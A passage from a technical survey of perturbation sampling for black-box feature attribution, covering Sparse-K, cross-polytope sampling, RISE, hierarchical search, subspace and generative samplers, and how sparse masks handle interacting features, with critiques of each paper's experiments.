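Pairing each mask with its complement doesn't help someone who wants to stay near x. If a mask removes one word out of twenty, its complement removes the other nineteen, so half the queries are always at least as far from x as they would be with masks that remove half the words.

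### Sparse-K sampling

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) tests an intermediate number of changes on language models. It scores each sentence of a context by how much it contributed to a model's answer. To save money, the method uses a smaller open model to calculate how likely that answer is when some sentences are masked, then computes the scores from the results with a weighted linear regression.

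Their sampling scheme, Sparse-K, makes k features "active" in each mask, where k is √d, 2√d or 4√d. The budget is

n = c · log K,

where c is at most d and K is presumably the same as k. Picov and Goru describe the cost as logarithmic in the number of features. But c itself grows with d, and when c = d the budget grows faster than in direct proportion to d.

The test used HotpotQA, a set of questions for which annotators have marked the supporting sentences. Picov and Goru selected 989 items and grouped them by number of sentences, although the group sizes they report add up to only 418. They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the top-scoring sentences and the marked ones.

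| Sentences | Items | Sparse-K | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.903 | 0.797 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.561 | 0.386 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.445 | 0.212 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.355 | 0.193 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.632 | 0.246 |

Sparse-K had the higher overlap in every group, but Picov and Goru chose the best setting for each group on the same items they used to report the result. This hardly matters for contexts of 9 to 11 sentences, where the top three settings scored between 0.342 and 0.355 and the gap to leave-one-out is about four standard errors. It matters much more for the longest contexts, where the top three scored 0.632, 0.421 and 0.323 on only 24 items.

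Sparse-K also uses more queries than leave-one-out in this comparison. Its best setting for 9 to 11 sentences is c = d and k = 2√d. For 11 sentences, the formula with natural logarithms gives about 21 queries, while leave-one-out uses 11. Some of the gain could come from the extra queries.

The paper also does not explain whether "active" sentences are kept or removed, so it is unclear how sparse the masks were. With 9 to 11 sentences, 2√d is between 6 and 7, so the masks remove either about 35% or about 65% of the context, and neither is sparse. The larger setting, 4√d, did best in three of the five groups, but it exceeds the number of sentences whenever there are fewer than 16. The code must have limited it in a way the paper does not describe.

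The results are still evidence against relying on leave-one-out for this task. The smaller model's likelihoods contain no sampling noise, so the variance formula can't explain why leave-one-out did worse. A more likely reason, apart from the unequal budgets, is that several sentences can support the same answer, so removing one changes little. An experiment to find out how many sentences a mask should remove would have to vary that number while keeping the number of queries the same.

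## What does sampling in the convex hull of axis-aligned points do?

Changing one feature at a time keeps the samples sparse but leaves the space between the axes unexplored. With numeric features, one way to fill that space is to treat the single-feature changes as corners and sample from the region they enclose. The corners are the 2d points at distance r from x in either direction along each axis. The region is their convex hull, which consists of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This shape is called a cross-polytope, and it is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three.

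A point x + u lies in the cross-polytope exactly when |u₁| + … + |u_d| ≤ r, so the features share a total change of at most r. One feature can change by r, two by r/2 each, or all d by r/d each. In a cube with sides of length 2r, every feature can change by r at once, as happens at each of its 2^d corners.

| d | Vertices of the cross-polytope | Corners of the cube | Share of the cube that the cross-polytope fills | Typical distance of a uniform sample from x |
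|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.58r |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 17% | 0.55r |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.29r |
| 100 | 200 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ | 0.14r |

The main advantage of this region is that an explainer can feasibly query all 200 of its vertices at d = 100. But the region fills only 1/d! of the cube's volume.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) studies a more general version, deriving the convex hull of all the pictures an attacker can produce by changing up to t pixels. The hull contains the points in the box of allowed pixel values whose changes add up to at most t, with each change measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. For t = 1, the hull fills 1/d! of the box wherever x lies in the box. At d = 20, allowing up to two changes makes the hull about a million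 times larger, but it still fills only 4 × 10⁻¹³ of the box.

### Drawing the samples

To sample uniformly from the cross-polytope, draw d + 1 random numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their sum. This gives weights w₀, w₁, …, w_d from the Dirichlet distribution in which all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1 are equally likely. Then, for each feature j, flip a coin to decide whether to increase or decrease it, and change it by r·wⱼ. The remaining weight, w₀, is the weight on x.

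Averaging the vertices with 2d random weights, one for each vertex, does not give uniform samples, because the weights on opposite vertices partly cancel. At d = 100, these samples lie only about 0.07r from x, half the distance of uniform samples.

A one-sided version suits features that have a reference value. Its vertices are x and the d copies of x in which one feature takes its reference value, which are the same inputs used in leave-one-out. Each sample uses d + 1 weights, generated as before, and moves feature j a fraction wⱼ of the way to its reference value. With 100 superpixels, the average patch moves about 1% of the way to grey. A word is either present or absent, so for text only the vertices are real inputs.

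### Samples that change everything slightly

The mean square of a Dirichlet weight gives the typical distance of a sample from x. For d + 1 weights it is 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)), so the mean squared change in each feature is

2r² / ((d + 1)(d + 2)).

Summing this over the d features and taking the square root gives a typical distance from x of roughly r·√(2/d), or 0.14r at d = 100. At the same d, uniform samples from a ball of radius r, the kind of region Shrestha and colleagues sample from, would typically lie 0.99r from x.

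A uniform sample also changes every feature, even though each vertex differs from x in only one. At d = 100, a feature changes by about 0.01r on average, and the largest of the 100 changes averages only about 0.05r. The probability that some feature changes by more than r/2 is d/2^d, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 20 features and 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for 100.

In high dimensions, sampling from the cross-polytope is almost the same as adding independent noise to every feature. The sum of the exponential numbers varies by only about 10% at d = 100, so dividing by it changes little. Without that division, each feature gets an exponential number with a random sign, which is Laplace noise, an option GLIME already offers.

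Small changes also make noisy outputs harder to use. If the model is linear and its outputs contain random noise, the precision of a regression coefficient depends on the mean squared change in that feature. This mean is r²/d for queries spread evenly over the vertices. Uniform samples from the same hull need (d + 1)(d + 2)/(2d) times as many queries for the same precision, which is about 52 times as many at d = 100. An explainer could instead make r about seven times larger for the uniform samples. They would then be as far from x as the original vertices were, and the two designs would be equally precise.

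### Sparse samples lie on small faces

The cross-polytope contains sparse points on its low-dimensional faces. An edge joins two vertices on different axes, so a point on it changes at most two features. In general, a point on a face with k vertices changes at most k features. A uniform sample from the whole region has zero probability of landing on one of these faces, so an explainer has to sample from them directly. It picks k features, gives each a random sign, draws k Dirichlet weights and multiplies them by r.

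| Vertices of the face (k) | Number of such faces, d = 100 | Average change in each chosen feature | Typical distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | r | r |
| 2 | 19,800 | 0.5r | 0.82r |
| 5 | 2.4 billion | 0.2r | 0.58r |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.1r | 0.43r |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.01r | 0.14r |

Because the total change is fixed at r, spreading it over more features brings the samples closer to x. With masks, by contrast, removing more features moves the samples farther from x.

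### What the vertices determine

If the model is affine (linear plus a constant), its output at a weighted average of the vertices is the same weighted average of its outputs at the vertices. The outputs at the 2d vertices therefore determine the model everywhere in the hull. An affine model has only d + 1 unknowns, so the extra outputs can be used to check the assumption that the model is affine. Under that assumption, the outputs at the two opposite vertices on an axis have the same sum for every axis, so unequal sums prove that the model is not affine.

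A convex function, which never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, reaches its maximum over the hull at a vertex. This is because its value at a weighted average of the vertices can't exceed the same weighted average of its values at the vertices. On a cube, the maximum could be at any of the 2^d corners. The values at the vertices don't determine the minimum, and most trained networks aren't convex.

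Without such assumptions, sampling only the vertices can miss much of the model's behavior. Suppose the output near x is u₁·u₂, the product of the changes in the first two features. Only one feature changes at each vertex, so the output is zero at all of them, as it would be for a model that always outputs zero. But halfway along the edge between the first two axes, the output is r²/4. The explainer can also miss the effect of a single feature. The function u₁·(r² − u₁²) is zero at x and at every vertex because the output rises and falls back to zero within the distance r.

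Uniform sampling inside the hull would hardly detect the product either. At d = 100, the product's typical size in the samples is about 0.0002r², less than a thousandth of its maximum. It is easy to detect at points on the edge between the two axes, but the hull has 19,800 edges to search.

Linear functions also show that volume can be misleading in high dimensions. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen find the largest value of a linear function over their hull by adding the t largest increases that single pixels can cause. If the single-pixel increases are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and the attacker may change two pixels, the largest total increase is 0.7. Dropping the condition that pixel values stay inside the box raises this to 0.8, because the whole allowance can then go to the first pixel. Yet at d = 20, dropping the condition increases the volume by only about 0.002%. Using the tighter bound, Shapira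 and Drachsler-Cohen made an existing robustness checker between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

### Related uses in optimisation and neural networks

No published explanation method appears to score features by sampling the convex hull of axis-aligned points. The most closely related work is in optimisation and in research on the internal structure of networks.

*A gradient estimator via L1-randomization for online zero-order optimization* (Akhavan, Pontil and colleagues, 2022) estimates gradients from two queries at random points on the surface of a cross-polytope. For a linear model with d features and a cross-polytope of radius r, the slope of feature j can be estimated by taking half the difference in output between opposite points x + u and x − u, then multiplying it by d/r and by the sign of uⱼ. One pair gives such an estimate for every slope, and each is correct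 on average. But the standard error from a single pair is about 1.4 times the length of the whole vector of slopes. Reducing it to a tenth of that length takes about 200 pairs, or 400 queries, however many features there are. For 100 features, 101 well-chosen queries would give the exact slopes of a linear model, so random pairs are worth using only when d far exceeds the query budget and a few slopes dominate.

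*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) is closer to explanation because it measures how far from x a network's gradient stays the same. In a network of rectified linear units, each hidden neuron is either on or off, and the inputs that share one on-off pattern form a convex region in which the network is linear. If all the vertices of a cross-polytope have the same pattern, so does every point inside it. Testing a given radius therefore takes 2D vertices for D pixel values, compared with 2^D for a cube. A binary search then finds the largest radius that passes.

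This test needs access to the hidden neurons, and the regions it finds can be very small. For an ordinary network trained on MNIST digits, the median radius was 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps. Lee and colleagues also developed a training method that made the median radius ten times larger without reducing the network's 98% accuracy. For colour photographs with about 270,000 values, each radius would require more than half a million vertices. They considered this too much computation without a cluster of graphics processors, so they compared gradients at sampled points instead.

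### Counting the neurons that switch

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, use far fewer vertices by giving up the feature axes. Their subject is grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They measure local complexity, which is roughly the number of neurons that switch on or off near an input:

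1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, usually 25, and move a distance r, usually 0.005, both ways along each. This gives the 50 vertices of a randomly oriented cross-polytope.
2. Run the vertices through the first layer and count the neurons whose input is positive at some vertices and negative at others.
3. Pass the vertices on to the next layer and count again, continuing through the network.

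The count is exact in the first layer. A neuron's input there is an affine function of the image, so the neuron's boundary is flat and cuts the hull only if there are vertices on both sides of it. In deeper layers, earlier neurons have bent the neighbourhood, so the hull of the transformed vertices only approximates its shape. Humayun and colleagues measured this distortion in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. It stayed low for radii up to 0.014 but grew almost exponentially with depth for larger radii.

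Even with distortion, the count never exceeds the number of neurons that switch inside the neighbourhood, because a neuron's input changes continuously and must cross zero between a vertex where it is positive and one where it is negative. The count can be too low, because a neuron may switch inside the neighbourhood and still have the same sign at all 50 vertices. But if the count is zero in every layer, it is exact, because the neighbourhood stays unbent until some neuron switches. The network is then linear throughout that 25-dimensional hull, but may not be in the remaining directions.

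One validation test used a linear network without constant terms, centred on the origin. Every neuron there has equal and opposite inputs at opposite vertices, so the method was bound to count them all and the test could not have failed. A better test compared the count with the exact number of linear regions around 500 training digits, at 20 stages of training. Both rose and fell in a similar way, which supports using the count to measure trends, although the two numbers measure different things.

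In their main experiments, Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity around the data often fell early in training, then rose and fell again. The final fall began before the networks became resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause errors. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) define local complexity without cross-polytopes, as the average density of the boundaries between linear regions near the data after adding a little random noise to the network's constant terms. They prove that a suitable constant times this density limits how much the output varies over the data, which suggests a possible link to robustness.

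Both measures count neurons rather than score features. The count could help an explainer judge whether a linear surrogate is suitable near x, but not which pixels matter, because random directions mix all the pixels. At r = 0.005, a vertex typically changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.00009.

### Hulls of nearest neighbours

In *Dual feature-based and example-based explanation methods*, Konstantinov, Kozlov and colleagues (2025) score features by sampling from a convex hull of training examples, rather than of points on the axes, to avoid unrealistic inputs. The method takes the K nearest neighbours of x, adds x itself, and finds the vertices of their convex hull. It then draws random Dirichlet weights for the vertices, queries the model on each weighted average and fits a linear regression to the weights. Each coefficient estimates the model's output at one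 vertex, so the coefficients also show which neighbours have the highest predictions. A second least-squares fit converts the coefficients into feature scores.

By default, the method draws three samples per neighbour, so the budget depends on K rather than on the number of features, which is appealing in high dimensions. But when there are fewer vertices than features, the samples cover only part of the space. For example, ten neighbours and x span at most ten dimensions. With 100 features, infinitely many sets of scores then fit the same outputs, and the usual least-squares solution is the one with the smallest length. Konstantinov and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce incorrect results.

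Konstantinov and colleagues also point out that uniform weights do not give uniform samples in the hull. The samples gather where the vertices are densest, which they see as an advantage because it reflects the data. But the samples centre on the average of the vertices rather than on x. With 11 vertices, the samples' typical distance from that average is 29% of the vertices' typical distance from it. Konstantinov and colleagues suggest changing the Dirichlet distribution when samples should lie closer to x.

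Samples from inside the hull can also be unrealistic. For example, the average of two photographs looks like a double exposure. If the neighbours are far apart, the hull can include regions that contain no data.

The first experiment used a linear model with seven features plus a little noise. Its true coefficients were 10, −20, −2, 3 and three zeros. The average scores over 1,000 explanations were all within 0.11 of these values. This shows little bias, but the averages don't measure how accurate each explanation is.

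The second experiment suggests a flaw. The model was −x₁² + 2x₂ plus noise, with both features between 15 and 16. In the middle of that range, its slopes are −31 and 2, or −1.00 and 0.06 when scaled to unit length. The reported importances were −0.95 and 0.37, which overstate the second feature's importance about sixfold. The likely cause is that the final conversion to feature scores has no constant term, so the scores reflect the overall level of the output as well as its slopes. A rough calculation without a constant gives −0.92 and 0.39, close to the reported values. The first experiment could not reveal this problem because its model had no constant term.

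Two further experiments compared the method with LIME, using 30 samples for each explanation. One used artificial data with two features, and the other used 9,568 power-plant records with four features. The test points lay at or near the edge of the training data, where LIME's samples are most likely to fall outside it. On the power-plant data, the method's mean squared error for a random forest was 110, compared with 282 for LIME. For a nearest-neighbour model, the method's error was 84. LIME's figure is misprinted but is presumably 173.

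These errors measure only how well the surrogate matches the model at x. A constant surrogate equal to f(x) would have zero error but explain nothing, so the comparison doesn't show that the feature scores are better than LIME's. Finding the vertices of the hull can also take a lot of computation, although this is less of a problem when there are fewer neighbours than features, because every neighbour is then normally a vertex. No experiment that scored features used more than seven of them, so the method is untested in high dimensions, where its small number of samples would matter most.

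## Can the number of dimensions be reduced before sampling?

The number of queries an explanation needs grows with the number of features, d, and d is partly the user's choice. A text of 1,000 words may have only 50 sentences, so leave-one-out takes 1,001 queries for the words but 51 for the sentences. Grouping features like this is the simplest way to reduce d. Another way is to keep the features but change them only in the few directions in which real data vary.

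### What a group's score means

An explainer that treats a sentence as one feature keeps or removes all the sentence's words together, so the sentence's score measures their joint effect. In an additive model, the joint effect is the sum of the words' separate effects, so a score of 0.3 could come from one word that contributes 0.3 or ten words that contribute 0.03 each.

A sentence can also score zero even though its words matter. In "the plot is dull but the acting is superb", "dull" might lower a sentiment score by 0.4 and "superb" might raise it by 0.4, so removing the whole sentence leaves the sentiment score unchanged. Smaller groups would separate the two words, but a fixed budget limits how many groups an explainer can score, as the experiment with the astronaut photograph showed for image regions.

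Sometimes a joint score is more informative than separate ones. In the spam filter, removing word 3 or word 4 alone doesn't change the output, but removing a group that contains both words lowers it by 0.3.

### Coarse masks for pictures

Superpixels fix the groups of pixels before the first query, and their borders may not match what the model uses. *RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead uses coarse random masks with shifting borders. The method draws a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is one with probability 1/2 and zero otherwise. It enlarges the grid to 256 × 256 with smooth transitions and cuts out a 224 × 224 window at a random position. Multiplying the picture by this mask dims some areas down to zero. There are 2⁴⁹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, possible grids, compared with 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible masks if each pixel were independently set to zero or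 one.

RISE scores a pixel by averaging the model's output over all masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if the masks contained only zeros and ones, this score would be the model's average output when the pixel is kept. RISE does not subtract the average output when the pixel is removed, so an irrelevant pixel gets the model's overall average output instead of zero. For the spam filter, the same formula would give 0.825 for word 1 and 0.625 for each of the sixteen irrelevant words.

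This does not affect the ranking when there are enough masks, but it adds noise when there are few, as it does in estimates of Banzhaf values from averages. Even if the model always returned the same value, 4,000 masks of zeros and ones would give scores that varied by about 1.6% of that value.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks on one ImageNet network, VGG16, and 8,000 on another, ResNet50. They tested its pixel scores by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring the area under the curve of the class probability, where lower is better. They also inserted pixels into a blurred copy in the same order, where higher is better. For ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694. But LIME used only 1,000 samples, which may partly explain its worse results.

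Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE's maps can be noisy, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes. Researchers still use RISE as a black-box method for comparison. For example, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid.

### Splitting only the groups that matter

An explainer can also start with large groups and divide only those that affect the output. Suppose 3 of 1,024 items matter. The explainer removes each half of the list in turn, splits any half whose removal changes the output, and repeats the process on the smaller groups. After ten rounds, each remaining group contains one item.

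With three relevant items, the search splits one block in the first round, at most two in the second, and at most three in each of the other eight. That makes at most 27 splits, or 55 queries including the one for x. If the three items are neighbours in the same block of four, 23 queries are enough. Leave-one-out always takes 1,025. A method that received only yes-or-no answers would need at least 28, since log₂ C(1,024, 3) is about 27.4.

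The search fails if effects cancel within a block. Suppose item 5 contributes 0.3 to the output, item 400 contributes −0.3 and item 900 contributes 0.2. Removing items 1 to 512 does not change the output, so the explainer discards all of them and finds only item 900. Checking the scores against the total effect would not expose the mistake, because removing all 1,024 items lowers the output by 0.2, which is item 900's score. Most searches ignore changes below some threshold, so they can also miss effects that nearly cancel.

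Repeating the search with the items in a different order can help. A search in random order misses items 5 and 400 about one time in three, so five such searches would all miss them only about 0.4% of the time. Together they would take fewer than 300 queries. Reordering is practical for the columns of a table, but shuffling pixels would break up the regions that make grouping useful.

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, avoid cancellation by assuming that it cannot happen. Their method, h-Shap, divides a picture into quadrants, queries all 16 combinations of kept quadrants and computes a Shapley value for each quadrant. It then divides only the quadrants with values above a threshold. With γ parts per split, n pixels and k relevant pixels, it takes at most

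2^γ · k · log_γ(n)

queries. For a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels this is 160 per relevant pixel.

h-Shap's guarantee requires that a picture is positive exactly when at least one part of it is positive, as when one infected cell makes a blood smear infected. Under this assumption, no part of the picture can count against the prediction. If h-Shap splits the picture down to single pixels and uses a threshold of zero, its scores are the exact Shapley values, which are the same for every relevant pixel. The assumption is reasonable for detecting a lesion, but not for a sentiment score or a loan decision, where some evidence can support the prediction and some can count against it.

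*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) presents Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), a method that makes no such assumption and offers no such guarantee. HiPe replaces overlapping blocks of a picture with their mean colour. It then repeats this with smaller blocks wherever the drop in output was at least halfway between the smallest and largest drops recorded so far.

On MS COCO photographs, HiPe took 0.94 seconds per explanation and RISE took 25.9. HiPe's highest-scoring point fell inside the labelled object in 54.6% of cases, compared with 55.6% for RISE. HiPe did better on insertion and RISE on deletion, so HiPe was much faster with little loss of accuracy on these measures.

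HiPe ignores any block whose removal raises the output, even if a small part of the block supports the prediction. A strong region can also keep a weaker one from being divided. If removing one block lowers the output by 0.5 and removing another lowers it by 0.2, the cutoff is about 0.25, so the second block is not divided. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe also misses cases where two separate regions have a larger combined effect than the sum of their individual effects, which RISE can detect with enough masks.

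### Sampling inside a local subspace

Grouping does not help much when the features are table columns with no natural order. But columns often vary together, and an explainer can use this to reduce the number of directions it samples. Jia, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Quality of Explanations with Local Embedding Perturbations*, base such a method, LEAP, on local intrinsic dimension, which is the intrinsic dimension of the data around x. LEAP works as follows:

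1. Find the k training rows nearest to x, where k is five times the number of columns.
2. Estimate the local dimension from their distances r₁ to r_k, as −1 divided by the average of ln(rⱼ/r_k) over the first k − 1 neighbours.
3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to fit a flat subspace of that dimension to the neighbours.
4. Project x onto the subspace, draw 500 random points there, map them back to the original columns and query the model.

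If a table has 30 columns but a local dimension of 4, the samples vary in only four directions. The explainer then estimates four slopes and an intercept instead of 31 coefficients, but the samples give no information about the other 26 directions. So many sets of feature scores fit the outputs equally well, as with samples from the hull of a few nearest neighbours.

Jia and colleagues tested LEAP on eleven small public datasets, using models with known explanations. For logistic regressions, they measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true coefficients, which is 1 when the two are proportional. LEAP averaged 0.92, against 0.86 for Gaussian noise around x. For decision trees, they used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well the chosen features matched those on the path to the prediction. LEAP averaged 0.88 and Gaussian noise 0.83. LEAP did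 at least as well as Gaussian noise on every dataset.

LEAP's advantage on logistic regressions probably does not come from more realistic samples, because the slopes of a logistic regression are proportional to its coefficients everywhere, even far from the data. Plain Gaussian noise would reach a similarity of 1 with enough samples, so its lower score must have another cause, such as the sample size or LIME's penalty. The datasets also have few columns for a test of high-dimensional sampling. The widest, Ionosphere, has 34, and LEAP improved the similarity there only from 0.91 to 0.92.

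In another test, Jia and colleagues explained a random forest that labels YouTube comments as spam. They added ten more copies of the word that most supported the opposite label. This changed the label for 95.4% of comments with LEAP and 87.3% with Gaussian noise.

Their main measure of a good neighbourhood is harder to interpret. On a dataset with two columns, they report an average local dimension of 18.4 for samples from Gaussian noise, though the true dimension cannot exceed two. The estimate is large when a sample is so far from the training data that all its neighbours are almost equally distant. It therefore seems to detect distance from the data rather than dimension, which still makes it useful as a warning.

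### Noise at right angles to the data

In *EMaP*, Vu, Mai and Thai (2025) do the opposite of LEAP and remove the part of the noise that lies along the data's subspace. They argue that noise at right angles to that subspace better preserves the data's shape, for example by leaving open the gap in a C-shaped cloud of points.

The theorem concerns a set of points in a flat subspace, where each point moves a small distance r. Distortion here means half the largest change in the distance between any two points. If two points a distance L apart move directly away from each other within the subspace, the distance grows by 2r. If they move in opposite directions at right angles to the subspace, it becomes √(L² + 4r²), an increase of about 2r²/L. For L = 1 and r = 0.01, these increases are 0.02 and 0.0002.

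By the theorem, for small enough r, no movement at right angles to the subspace distorts the distances more than the worst movement within it. This is a worst-case comparison, since moving all the points equally within the subspace doesn't distort the distances at all. The theorem also doesn't show that the samples are realistic, because shifting a whole dataset off its subspace preserves every distance even though none of the shifted points is like the original data. It doesn't cover the model or the quality of an explanation either.

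Vu and colleagues supplement the theorem with simulations that compare the clusters and loops in the data before and after adding noise. On five artificial and five real datasets, noise at right angles to the subspace generally changed the clusters and loops less than noise along it.

EMaP uses UMAP, a method for mapping data to fewer dimensions, to find a subspace of only two or three dimensions. It removes that subspace's directions from the noise, adds what remains to x and to a few training examples from each class, then weights the samples by their distance from x on the map. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so removing two or three directions leaves over 99% of the noise's squared length. EMaP's noise is therefore nearly the same as ordinary Gaussian noise, and the number of dimensions hardly falls.

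In experiments with 1,000 queries per explanation, EMaP identified the words used by sentiment classifiers more accurately than LIME on four sets of reviews. On pictures of clothing, it also improved the log-odds score, which measures how much the prediction changes after erasing the most important pixels, but on MNIST it did about as well as LIME. No baseline added ordinary noise to the same training examples with the same weights, so these results do not show that the direction of the noise caused the improvements.

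EMaP took about four minutes to compute the map for 60,000 pictures, then 1.3 to 1.5 seconds per explanation, roughly twice as long as LIME. The noise had a radius of only 0.0001, for pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. EMaP therefore measures slopes, as C-LIME does, rather than the effect of removing a feature.

### Samples from a generative model

A flat subspace describes photographs poorly, but a generative model can learn a better description. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) tests two such models with LIME. One is a normalizing flow, a network that converts a picture into a vector of Gaussian numbers and back. POMELO mixes the vector for x with a random one and converts the result into a new picture. The other is a diffusion model, which adds noise to x and then removes it with some randomness, producing a variation on x.

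Every part of the image can change a little in POMELO's samples, so POMELO replaces the zeros and ones of a mask with numbers that measure how similar each superpixel is to the original. It then fits LIME's linear surrogate to these numbers. POMELO makes the samples more realistic but doesn't reduce the number of coefficients, because the surrogate still has one per superpixel.

Ademi and colleagues explained a classifier of hair colour on portraits from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with 800 queries per explanation. They measured how far the samples were from the training pictures in the internal features of a network, where a lower score means more typical:

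| Pictures | Score |
|---|---|
| Samples from the flow | 398 |
| Real portraits | 413 |
| Samples from the diffusion model | 415 |
| Superpixels replaced by their mean colour | 423 |
| Superpixels blurred | 496 |
| Superpixels replaced by grey | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, mostly not of people | 640 |
| Superpixels replaced by black | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, faces with black patches resemble portraits less than pictures of other subjects do. But faces with patches replaced by their mean colour, LIME's default, are almost as typical as real portraits. This is probably because the pictures are only 64 × 64 pixels. With the 65 superpixels given in the main text (the appendix says 35), each covers about 63 pixels, so replacing one with its mean colour may remove little information.

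The flow's explanations overlapped most with human outlines of the hair. The model might also use other parts of the picture, so this overlap does not prove that the flow's explanations are more accurate. Ademi and colleagues therefore ran deletion and insertion tests, but each sampler tended to do best when the test replaced pixels the same way the sampler did, and they drew no firm conclusion. The same bias may have helped RISE, whose masks and deletion test both set pixels to zero.

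Generating 1,000 samples took about 5 seconds with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model, compared with about 2 for ordinary replacement.

### Do the samples need to be realistic?

The best argument for realistic samples is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs may be unrelated to its behaviour on real ones. In the CelebA experiment, black patches made the classifier predict black hair more often, so an explanation based on them partly reflects the effect of the patches' colour.

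Unrealistic samples also make it possible to deceive an explainer. Vu and colleagues describe an attack in which an operator trains a classifier to recognise an explainer's queries, then sends those queries to a harmless model while using a biased one for real applicants. In their tests on images, such classifiers easily recognised samples from LIME and SHAP but were much less successful with those from EMaP.

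The best argument against realistic samples is that they cannot separate features that always occur together. Suppose a loan model's output is x₁, the applicant's monthly income, and a second column, x₂, always equals x₁. Income is scaled so that the average is 0 and this applicant's is 1. Replacing only x₁ with its average changes the output by 1, while replacing only x₂ has no effect. A realistic sampler that keeps x₂ = 1 must also set x₁ to 1, so each column gets a Shapley value of 0.5, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

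Sarpong and Commey call the two approaches marginal and conditional value functions. A marginal function replaces the missing features without regard to the remaining ones, whereas a conditional function draws values that fit them. The two agree in general only if the features are independent.

Ademi and colleagues give a similar example. If every blond celebrity in the training data had blue eyes, the sampler would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both. They consider this useful because it reveals a correlation that the model might have learned. But the eyes would get a high score even if the model used only the hair, so the explanation reflects both the data and the model.

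Correlated samples also require more queries. If two features have a correlation of 0.95 in the samples, the variance of their coefficients in a linear regression is about ten times higher than with independent samples, so the same precision takes about ten times as many queries. The generative model can also be inaccurate, and training one requires the explained model's training data or similar data, which users of a commercial service may not have.

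An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's gender should change that column while keeping the others fixed, even if this produces some unlikely applicants. Someone who wants to know which information in real applications predicts the model's decisions needs realistic samples. If the operator might be dishonest, unrealistic queries alone are not enough. When the operator is trustworthy, running both methods helps separate direct use from correlation. If a column scores highly with realistic samples but changing it, alone or together with other columns, has no effect, its score probably comes from correlation.

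## What do sparse perturbations miss when features interact?

Removing one feature at a time measures each feature's effect while all the others are present. If two features interact, the effect of each depends on whether the other is there, so their scores depend on which masks are used, even when there is no noise and enough compute to evaluate every mask. Words 3 and 4 of the spam filter are the simplest example.

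### Redundancy and double counting

Leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero, because either one alone satisfies the OR. Its scores add up to 0.6, although removing every word lowers the output by 0.9.

With independent masks, word 3 matters only when word 4 is missing, which happens with probability 1 − p. Word 3's coefficient is therefore 0.3(1 − p), so it falls as the masks become sparser.

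Now suppose words 3 and 4 form a phrase, such as "free money", that counts only when both words are present. The term becomes 0.3·(z₃ AND z₄). Removing either word sets this term to zero, so leave-one-out gives each word 0.3. The scores add up to 1.2 because leave-one-out counts the phrase twice.

| Design | Words 3 and 4, OR | Words 3 and 4, AND |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one word from the full email | 0 | 0.3 |
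| Independent masks, p = 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.285 |
| Independent masks, p = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Add one word to an empty email | 0.3 | 0 |

The right score depends on the question. The first row suits a spammer who can delete only one word from this email, since deleting one of two alternative spellings achieves nothing. Adding a word to an empty email shows whether that word is enough on its own. The Shapley value divides the total effect of 0.9 among the words, and the coefficients at p = 0.5 describe a word's average effect in emails that have lost about half of their other words.

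The Shapley value and the masks at p = 0.5 avoid both the zero scores and the double counting, but they give the same scores for the OR and AND filters. A user who sees a score of 0.15 for each word can't tell whether either word is enough on its own or both are needed.

Four queries are enough to tell OR from AND for a single pair. Subtracting the outputs without word 3 and without word 4 from the output with both words, then adding the output without either, gives −0.3 for OR and +0.3 for AND. A negative value means that the words are redundant, and a positive one means that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

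Redundancy in larger groups is harder to find with sparse masks. If five sentences of a document state the same fact, removing any four of them may change nothing. At p = 0.95, only one mask in 3.2 million removes all five, compared with one in 32 at p = 0.5.

### Too many interactions to test

There are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples among 100 features. With 1,000 features there are already 499,500 pairs and 166 million triples.

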